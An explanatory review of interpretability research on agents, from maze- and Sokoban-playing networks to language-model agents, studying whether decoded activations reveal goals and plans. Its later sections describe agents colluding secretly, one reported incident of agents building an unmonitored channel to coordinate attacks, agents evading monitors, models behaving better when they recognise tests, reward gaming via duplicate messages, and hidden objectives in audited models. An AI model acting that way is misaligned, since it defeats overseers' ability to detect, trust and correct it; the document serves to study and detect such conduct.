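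The objection limits how far the result generalises, but it doesn't make the analysis wrong, because testing whether joint analysis can explain misgeneralisation requires an agent that misgeneralises. A bigger limitation is that the detailed internal analysis covers only one network. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to study why such agents prefer an object's colour to its shape. They conclude that the agents learn to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Another cheese-seeking network might likewise rely on different features from those Mini and colleagues found.

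### Several goals in sequence

Later work tested whether an agent with several targets has separate channels for each. It used Heist, a related game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, but it mastered the game.

The agent used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, but they activated at different levels. Matching these activations to events in the agent's behaviour over whole runs showed that they jumped upwards whenever it picked up a key. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it completed each stage.

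The pattern suggests that raising all the activations should make the agent act as if it had already collected a key. The researchers tested this in a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms. Without intervention, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Lowering the activations should not make the agent skip a key, but when they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key 52% of the time. The researchers couldn't fully explain this result.

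Changes of this size may put the network into states it never normally enters. A gentler test set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, which is within their usual range. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others.

The result also raises the question of what the channels represented in the original maze. The cheese was the only object there, so a channel that represents the cheese would look exactly the same as one that represents whatever the mouse should collect next.

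## Do decoded future positions show that an agent plans?

The mouse saw the whole maze at every step, so it never had to find its way to something out of sight. The ForageWorld agents have to do this, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the agents plan. This claim is harder to test than a claim about goals, because a route that looks planned can also result from habit or memory.

The claim is also surprising because the agents are "model-free". A model-based agent has a built-in world model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and it uses these predictions to compare actions before choosing one. A model-free agent has no built-in world model, so if it plans, its network must have learned to do so in training.

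*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that doesn't require the agent to have a built-in model. By this definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

### How the ForageWorld agents forage

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps and then tested it in unfamiliar arenas. The agent started in the centre of a 96 by 96 grid and saw only a small area around itself, so it had to use its hidden state to remember the rest. A run could last up to 100,000 steps, but even good agents usually died sooner.

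The researchers matched each question about the agent with a set of methods:

| Question | Main methods |
|---|---|
| What goals does the agent pursue? | Regression on its choices, dividing runs into phases |
| How far back does it remember? | Decoding past positions, training agents without memory |
| How far ahead does it plan? | Decoding future positions, training without an added objective |
| How does it move through the arena? | Occupancy entropy, path analysis, tracking revisits |
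| Is the network the right size? | Training smaller and sparser networks |
| What does the hidden state represent? | Decoders, regressions that relate units to task variables |

The evidence for planning therefore comes mainly from decoding. None of these methods changes the activations while the agent is running.

At the start of a run, the agent walks in loops that begin and end near its starting point. The loops point in different directions and grow until they cover most of the arena. The agent then walks fairly directly between food patches it has already found, with some further exploration. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees, though only by eye. Walking straight back to a distant patch requires some kind of memory, but not comparing possible routes.

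To find out how the agents choose a patch, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 observations from five agents. They treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate at a previously visited patch. The predictors described the history of each patch.

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
| Cows (food) seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there | 0.095 |
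| Encounters with predators | −0.093 |
| Earlier meals there | −0.080 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 |
| Drinking there | 0.007 |

All the coefficients except the one for drinking are statistically significant. The two largest suggest that the agents return to patches that they visited recently and that had a lot of food. Still, the model predicts choices only a little better than guessing. Its fit statistics imply that about half of the observations are chosen patches, so guessing would give every outcome a probability of 0.5, while the fitted model gives a typical outcome 0.53.

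The regression also leaves out the distance to each patch. A patch that the agent left recently is usually close by, so the preference for recent patches may just be a preference for near ones. The effect of food is ambiguous too, because a choice is only included in the data if the agent eats. An agent that wandered between patches at random would eat more often at patches with more cows, and this could look like a preference in the regression.

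Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the third predictor as "uncertainty" and suggest that agents may visit such patches to reduce it. But the predictor measures the gap between the agent's estimate of its position and its true position, and the agent never observes its true position. It could only seek out this error if the error were correlated with something it does observe, such as unfamiliar terrain.

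Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2026) write that the agent plans its visits up to hundreds of steps ahead. The regression shows at most that its choices depend on events up to hundreds of steps earlier. This is evidence of memory, and a simple rule such as "go to the best patch you remember nearby" would produce the same dependence without planning. The researchers also acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish a planner from an agent that decides from moment to moment.

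### Decoding where the agent will be

The main evidence for planning is therefore internal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained ridge decoders of the form

$$\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta} = A h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state now and $\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta}$ is the predicted position $\Delta$ steps later, or earlier if $\Delta$ is negative. $A$ has two rows of 512 weights, one for each coordinate. Each value of $\Delta$ has its own decoder, which the researchers trained on the first 75% of each run and tested on the rest.

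The decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point with better-than-chance accuracy up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The same decoder worked across many arenas, so it didn't depend on the layout of any one arena. Accuracy improved during training. Decoders for the past and the future relied on overlapping units, but the overlap shrank at longer time spans.

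The 2026 article calls the result for future positions "a strong indicator of planning". Whether it is depends on what else could make these positions predictable. As a baseline, the researchers used the average distance the agent moves in the same time, which is roughly the error of guessing that it stays where it is. A decoder that has a smaller error than this baseline does more than output the current position.

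But if an agent moves steadily, a decoder could also beat the baseline by reading only the agent's current direction. Suppose an agent with no plan walks one cell per step and has a 1% chance at each step of picking a new direction at random. Ignoring the edges of the arena, it typically ends up about 46 cells away after 50 steps. The best guess from its current direction alone is that it will be 39 cells further along, and this guess is typically off by about 25 cells. Knowing the direction nearly halves the baseline error, although the agent hasn't decided where to go.

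The shape of the arena also helps the decoder. An agent 40 cells from the centre is only about 8 cells from the edge, and the ForageWorld agents often return to their starting point. A decoder can therefore beat the baseline by predicting that the agent will be slightly closer to the centre than it is now. The same prediction works equally well for past positions, so it could explain part of both results.

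A better baseline would predict the future position from the current position, the last few moves and the objects in view. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for their football players by training decoders on the last five observations. The ForageWorld data would also allow a stricter test that uses only moments just before the agent turns sharply. If the decoder predicts where the agent will be after the turn, steady movement can't explain its success.

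The researchers also tried to decode positions relative to the agent's own body, such as "20 cells ahead and 5 to the left", and did no better than chance. This is slight evidence against a stored route, since a route could easily take this form. But converting map directions into "ahead" and "left" requires a rotation that depends on which way the agent is facing. A linear decoder can't perform that rotation, so the failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

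### An objective that trained the map

The ForageWorld agents didn't learn from reward alone. Their networks had an additional output that estimated the agent's current position relative to its starting point, and training reduced the error of this estimate:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ the estimate. Since the estimate comes from the same hidden state as the agent's actions, this objective directly trains the network to store a position that can be read out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried several weights for the objective and chose 0.025, partly based on how well the network encoded position.

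In agents trained without the objective, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions. The map that the decoders read is therefore largely a product of that objective, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics".

A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. The training objective covers only the current position, so if the decoders found information about future positions beyond what position and direction provide, the network would have learned to represent it without direct training. We can't tell whether they did, because the necessary baselines are missing.

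Another problem comes from the agents trained without the objective, which earned less reward in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that leaving out the objective had little effect on how the agents moved. Either these agents still plan, and planning doesn't need the map that the decoders read, or they don't, and very similar movement is possible without planning. In both cases, the movement patterns and the decoded positions are less closely linked than the argument for planning requires.

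An agent could have a plan even if a map can't be decoded from its activations. For example, its network could store "keep going right for another 30 steps" without representing how far the agent is from its starting point. Trying to decode the next turn or the next patch in agents trained without the objective would be a fairer test of whether planning emerges from reward alone.

### Thinking time in Sokoban

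Research on another model-free agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, has gone further. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC on this game. Its best-known version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 activations per layer for each square. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrent memory.

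Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They ask whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner just because of how it works inside. In their view, a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from little data, and do better when it has more time to think. To test whether more time helped, they made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Waiting raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5%, but it didn't help a simpler recurrent network.

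This is good evidence that DRC keeps doing useful computation while it waits, but not that the computation involves a plan. DRC could be improving some other estimate, such as which box is most urgent.

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders on its activations. For each square, the decoders predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that often trace complete routes from boxes to targets. These decoders did far better than decoders that received only the board, so the network's computation had added to what a linear decoder could read from the input alone.

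Steady movement is a less plausible explanation here than in ForageWorld. A box usually stands still until the agent reaches it, so its current motion doesn't indicate where it will go. The decoded plans also improved while the agent waited, even though the board didn't change. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the box's planned route first goes through a corridor where it would get stuck, then changes a few computations later to a longer route that works.

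### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each square of the short route, they added the decoder's direction for "never" to the activations. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had taken that first step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

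They tested 200 levels in which the agent could walk either way and 200 in which it could push a box either way. As a control, they made edits of similar size with directions from untrained decoders.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
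| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, and their success varied widely, so a few individual comparisons are less clear than the averages suggest, but the overall pattern is still strong. Repeating the "never" edits is somewhat like walling off the short route, but the agent had to find the rest of the long route without further arrows. The decoded plan also changed to match the new route.

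These levels were simple and designed for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on standard hard levels with a DRC network they had trained. They measured decoding with the F1 score, which is 100 if a decoder finds every move and predicts no false ones. They then edited individual moves and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

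| Decoder | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions works. The researchers added this measure because the network often resisted edits that would have pushed a box where it couldn't reach a target. When the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

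In the second row, a decoder predicted the agent's future movements reasonably well, yet editing the activations it relied on rarely changed what the agent did. The same might be true of the decoders of future position in the ForageWorld study, and only editing the activations they rely on would show this.

The low score for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success of Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's route. The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation. The activations that represent the agent's path affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent wasn't pushing a box when it had to choose a route, whereas the standard levels mix walking with pushing.

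### Why the agent walks in circles

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) proposed that the agent does this to gain time to finish its plan, although it looks like a mistake from the behaviour alone. They tested this explanation on both the behaviour and the activations.

Most of the 13,702 recorded circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at matching times when the agent wasn't circling. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 otherwise. Worse plans have more room to improve, so the faster improvement during circles is weak evidence on its own.

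The interventions are more convincing. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Replacing a circle with an equally long wait left the agent's subsequent moves unchanged for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the agent mostly needed the time rather than the movement.

### How the network extends a path

In their 2025 study of how DRC builds its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan from individual channels of the hidden state, without decoders. High activity in a "box right" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They call such channels "path channels" and count 59 of them among the 96.

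The network's learned filters extend the paths. Pushing a box right moves it one square, so the filter for the push-right channel spreads activity one square to the right. Other filters extend paths backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps and letting another route take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

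The researchers tested whether the agent needs these channels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

They also edited the channels at 10,000 moments to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels representing box paths and 53.2% for those representing the agent's path. It worked about 99% of the time for channels that store only the next action, but it would do so even in an agent that never looked more than one step ahead. The box-path result is more relevant to planning, although this test also measures only the next action. Bush and colleagues' edits changed a whole route, so they complement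 this test.

Understanding the filters also led to the prediction that, if they extend the paths, strengthening them should keep longer paths stable. After the researchers multiplied these filters by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10. This is a single example, but behavioural statistics would not have suggested the change.

### Does having a plan count as planning?

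Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. They found strong evidence of plans in DRC but very little evidence of search. They couldn't decode a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time on a level didn't correlate with how much work a standard search program needed to solve it. They have low confidence in the conclusion that DRC doesn't search, because the network could evaluate plans in a way they didn't test.

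Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires evaluation, and their evidence for this is mostly examples where the agent drops a route that can't work. The 2025 study strengthens the case, because spreading negative values back from an obstacle is a way of rejecting a route for its consequences. Whether this is enough depends on how strictly we define evaluation, but understanding the mechanism helps us predict the agent more than deciding whether to call it planning.

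The Sokoban results are also fairly consistent. The main findings of the 2025 study held in four other networks trained from different random starts. The 2024 study also found a decodable plan in a network without recurrent memory, though extra steps didn't improve it. However, the three studies of DRC's internals share a co-author, so they aren't fully independent. They also had favourable conditions, since the agent sees the whole board and its hidden state has the same layout. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

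### An equivalent test for ForageWorld

In Sokoban, researchers changed the agent's decoded plan, and its actions changed to match. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such experiment. Their agents may well plan, but the evidence so far could also be explained by a position estimate, a tendency to keep walking in the same direction, and a memory of good patches.

A comparable experiment would put a forager between two known patches, one to its left and one to its right, at a moment when it is about to go left. The researcher would edit the hidden state so that the decoded position 50 steps later lies at the right-hand patch. The decoded current position has to stay the same, because an agent with a false estimate of where it is might go the wrong way without any change of plan. Let $w_0$ be the decoder's weights for the current horizontal position and $w_{50}$ those for the position 50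 steps ahead. The edit should then follow the direction

$$v = w_{50} - \frac{w_{50} \cdot w_0}{\lVert w_0 \rVert^2}\, w_0$$

which changes the decoded future but not the decoded present. The vertical position needs the same correction.

If the forager has a plan and the decoder reads it, the edit should send the forager to the right-hand patch more often than an equally large edit in a random direction. The forager should also walk around an obstacle placed in its way and stop at the patch to eat. If the edit only changed its direction of travel, the forager would get stuck or walk past the patch. If $v$ is close to zero, the experiment can't be done with this decoder, because the decoder's predicted future position would be little more than a rescaled estimate of the agent's current position.

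## Does the pairing work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent's action at one step may be a whole paragraph, whereas the forager only picked a direction. A single run can be 50,000 tokens long, and the activations differ at each token.

Many of these agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a third record alongside behaviour and activations. The network produces this reasoning as output and then receives it as input, so it is both behaviour and a kind of memory. The reasoning may state why the agent made a choice, or it may omit the real reason.

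The most important events are often rare. Suppose agents sabotage their task in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 86% of these runs but also flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 86 sabotaged runs and 999 others, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A monitor's detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

Most outsiders also can't record activations, because companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that returns text.

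### Diplomacy transcripts and another model's features

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory while negotiating alliances and often betraying them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen3-235B to play the game. They recorded 3,200 games from a training run that improved and 3,200 from one that didn't, then used sparse-autoencoder features and automated summaries to look for changes in behaviour.

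This study is an analysis of behaviour rather than a joint analysis, because the features don't come from the agent. The researchers gave the transcripts to Gemma 3 27B, a different and smaller language model, and applied an existing sparse autoencoder to Gemma's activations. The resulting features serve as automatic labels for the agent's text. A feature for Napoleon can show that the text refers to Napoleon, but not what happened inside Qwen when it wrote those words. Yan and colleagues present using a separate model as an advantage, because nobody needs access to the trained model.

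The researchers correlated about 262,000 features with the training step, using only text the agent wrote. A language model described the most promising features and merged similar ones into "meta-features". Separately, other language models summarised each game and each batch of games, then proposed hypotheses about what had changed. Three experts rated a selection of the hypotheses. Language-model judges then tried to tell which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without each hypothesis.

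| Source of hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts | Significantly improved the judges' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

The summaries helped the judges least, although the experts liked them best. The test disadvantages summaries because they often describe strategies that unfold over a whole game, and each passage had only 250 tokens. The counts for single features and summaries are also puzzling, since none of the nine examples printed for them reaches significance.

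The choice of passages also favoured the hypotheses. For a hypothesis that a pattern became more common, the researchers took the late passage from text where the pattern occurred and the early passage at random. A judge who knew the pattern could then pick the right passage even if the pattern had become only slightly more common. When the researchers drew both passages at random, the average gain from features fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points. This is reassuring, but the average gain is still far below the 34 to 53 points they report for their five leading meta-features.

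People benefited less consistently than the language-model judges. In a study with 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 feature-based hypotheses and 1 of 6 hypotheses from the summaries improved accuracy. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about using foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several passages in the foreign-language questions contained no foreign language, so a pattern that held across thousands of games misled people who saw only two short samples. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual results are very uncertain.

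Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent playing France. Its average score rose about 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games in each condition and report a t-statistic of 2.91, with p = 0.006. If the reported spreads of 2.24 and 8.06 are standard deviations, that t-statistic implies 20 games per condition. With ten, it would be about 2.1, just short of significance at the 5% level. The comparison also lacked a control with ten other pieces of advice, so the gain might have come from extra guidance of any kind.

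The method was more useful for finding behaviours to count. One feature tracked duplicate messages, which the agent had a reason to send because each message during a movement phase earned 0.02 points. On looking closer, the researchers found that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both patterns. Someone with access to Qwen's own activations could test whether the same internal direction produces both kinds of repetition by suppressing that direction and counting the duplicates again.

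Another feature separated the successful run from the unsuccessful one at batch 6, three batches before their rewards diverged. It tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. Simply counting successful tool calls might have revealed the difference just as early, but nobody had thought to do so.

### Combining activations across agents

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' own activations to study how they secretly work together against the interests of others. It cites as an example a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents built an unmonitored channel between their isolated environments and used it to coordinate attacks on a third party.

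In their main benchmark, four agents discuss a decision and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two agents first receive a secret instruction to push the worse option and agree on tactics in a private channel. The researchers trained a linear decoder to separate colluders from honest agents. It gives each agent a score, and they combined these scores in several ways. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, two of the combinations are

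$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{(1)}, \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{(1)} + s_{(2)}}{2} - \frac{s_{(3)} + s_{(4)}}{2}$$

The peak is the highest score in the group, and the split measures the gap between the top two agents and the other two. An invented example shows why the combination matters.

| Group | Scores | Peak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 1.2, 1.1, −0.9, −1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| All honest, one unusual agent | 1.3, 0.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

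The peak ranks the honest group as more suspicious, while the split ranks the groups correctly. But the split assumes exactly two colluders, and a real monitor wouldn't know how many there are. Another method, activation alignment, doesn't use the decoder and measures the similarity between the agents' full activations.

Rose and colleagues report results as AUROC, the ranking score also used for the Capture the Flag decoders, where chance is 0.5. On new committee scenarios, their decoders scored 1.00 for all four language models tested. They then applied the same decoders to a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary-sounding table talk. The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00.

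Language models that read the blackjack transcripts couldn't tell collusive games from non-collusive ones unless they were given examples of the type of signalling involved. When given examples from the committee task instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. Activations clearly helped here, although the comparison depends on how much information the text monitor is given in advance.

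The near-perfect scores warrant caution because the best method differed between models and tasks, and picking it after seeing the results overstates how well someone would do by choosing beforehand. The blackjack test also had only 20 honest games, so even a monitor that raised no false alarms in them could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 14%. On six other tasks, such as slipping a security flaw past code reviewers, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

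The methods transferred even less well to collusion that agents had not been instructed to commit. In one environment, two agents check each other's work, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough of it to verify. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods performed at chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. A language-model judge found open talk of collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

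### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In the committee task, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had. A decoder could therefore identify colluders by detecting the instruction rather than the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Refusers also received one sentence telling them they had declined.

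They compared three decoders on the activations of Qwen3-14B. The first followed the published method. For the second, they added refusers and other innocent agents to the honest examples. They trained the third on agents that all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to join the scheme. Values in the table are AUROC, except in the last row.

| Test | Published method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
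|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Same agents, instruction deleted from the text | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 45% |

The published method can't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. Adding refusers to the training data seems to fix this, but most of the improvement disappears when Mohsin and Rahman delete the instruction and private messages and rerun the same replies through the network. The decoder had mostly learned to detect the instruction and the sentence about declining. The deletion also gives the decoder inputs unlike those in its training, which could explain part of the drop. In repeats with another task and two other models, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

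The results for free choices are more encouraging. Joiners and refusers had the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.98. But the decoder is weak as a practical monitor. The basic version caught only 19%, and the 45% in the table comes from a version with extra honest examples. More examples of joiners didn't help.

The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and never mentioned it in a prompt. These agents voted for the target option 96% of the time in a pilot. The decoder trained with refusers separated them almost perfectly from agents with similar but honest training (AUROC 0.995). But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the groups without the implanted goal. The free-choice decoder raised no false alarms but found only 14% of the implanted groups. Either decoder may have detected a writing style the colluders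 picked up in training rather than their goal.

Mohsin and Rahman got better evidence that the decoded direction affects behaviour by removing it from the colluders' activations while the agents wrote. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, but was 43% when they removed a random direction instead. Adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, even when the edit was strong enough to garble their text. The agents seem to use this information when they collude, but it isn't enough to cause collusion by itself. This is the closest of the collusion results to the full pairing, because the researchers decoded a quantity, changed it and measured a behavioural rate again.

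### What a text monitor can see

In the same study, comparisons with text monitoring depend on whether the monitor runs before or after the vote. A monitor that runs after the vote can detect successful collusion just by checking whether anybody chose the colluders' option. This check has an AUROC of 0.990 but is useless before the vote. Language-model judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

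In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the target option before the vote, so text monitors often had little evidence to use. Mohsin and Rahman gave a monitor the option that every agent had argued for in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. They treat this as an upper bound for text monitors, but it can't be a strict one, because an ordinary language-model judge caught 25% at the same false-alarm rate, perhaps by using cues in tone or wording.

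The decoder's 86% is still far higher, but the activations contain traces of the secret instruction, while the public discussion doesn't. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using activations from the benefit of knowing the instruction. A simple word-based classifier that could read the agents' private prompts caught 49%, and a person with the same access would see the instruction. Activations are most useful when nobody can inspect the source of a goal, for example after an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document or fine-tuning has changed the weights.

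In one case, text worked better than activations. On published examples of agents colluding without being told to, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the activation decoder performed at chance. The agents in those examples discussed their collusion openly.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a share $q$ of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

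$$m = q\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

where the two values of $r$ are its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't recognise the test. Say it recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the rest. The measured rate is 2.8%. If real tasks almost never look like tests to the model, the rate in use would be close to 10%, and running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the difference.

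Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test", but the model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing runs with and without such remarks is also unreliable, because extreme or artificial scenarios may provoke both the remarks and unusual behaviour.

Intervening on activations is a better test. Researchers can find a direction that distinguishes obvious tests from realistic tasks, subtract it while the model works and measure misbehaviour again. Anthropic did an experiment of this kind before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the model's system card (2025), its safety report, that suppressing such representations increased misbehaviour in some cases.

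If removing the direction increases misbehaviour, the new rate still may not be the model's true rate. The direction may also represent suspicion or the harmfulness of a request, and removing either could make the model more reckless whether or not it detects a test. Besides using random edits as a control, researchers could apply the same edit on tasks that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour rises there too, the edit has changed more than evaluation awareness. They would also need to check that the model can still do ordinary work, since a confused model may look safer than it is because it can't carry out a harmful plan.

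A related problem is that monitors can become less effective when agents know about them. Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining both their messages and their internal state. The share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Most of the loss occurred because all the agents' scores shifted downwards, so resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of it. These agents had no chance to practise, and agents trained against the monitor might evade it more successfully.

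### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In an audit, investigators try to find a model's undesirable goals or habits without knowing what they are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not.

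This result supports greater access, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A document there describing the scoring systems' flaws might reveal more than any feature inside the network.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that shows clearer differences between the tools. It uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Additional training made the models less likely to admit these behaviours. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

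| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatic attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many automatically written beginnings of the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use activations. Steering towards honesty, which changes the model's activations, did worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any kind of model. The most useful internal tools were a second network that describes activations in words and a form of steering derived from prompts that elicit confessions. Each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

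The results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. With stronger training against confessions, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator worse. Simple internal methods can sometimes recover the content of the training documents, so the gains may partly reflect the artificial way the hidden behaviours were created.

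The best text tools may have done better because of their prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that activations contain less useful information than text. Those tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, and versions without them did no better than chat alone. Several internal tools instead examined activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts triggered the hidden behaviour, its most informative activations never occurred.

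The investigator also used some tools too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. As a result, a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that tools for reading activations didn't help AI agents predict a model's behaviour. A more capable investigator might benefit more from internal tools.

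AuditBench mostly tests which extra tool helps an investigator that can already chat with the model. A fairer test of whether pairing behavioural data with activations helps would give every investigator the same varied prompts and responses, but show only half of them the corresponding activations. That half could then look for differences in activations between prompts that produce similar answers.

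### Explaining agents without their activations

Even the text tools in AuditBench need more access than many outsiders have. For example, making a model write the user's next message requires control over the format of its input, which an ordinary chat interface may not allow. Monitoring a group of agents is harder still, because the methods for detecting collusion need activations from every agent. If the agents run on models from different companies, no single company would normally have all the activations.

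Outsiders can still examine logs closely. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, divide an agent's task into requirements. At each step, they record whether the agent acts as if it has met a requirement and whether the log contains evidence that it has. They separate information the agent writes from information its tools return.

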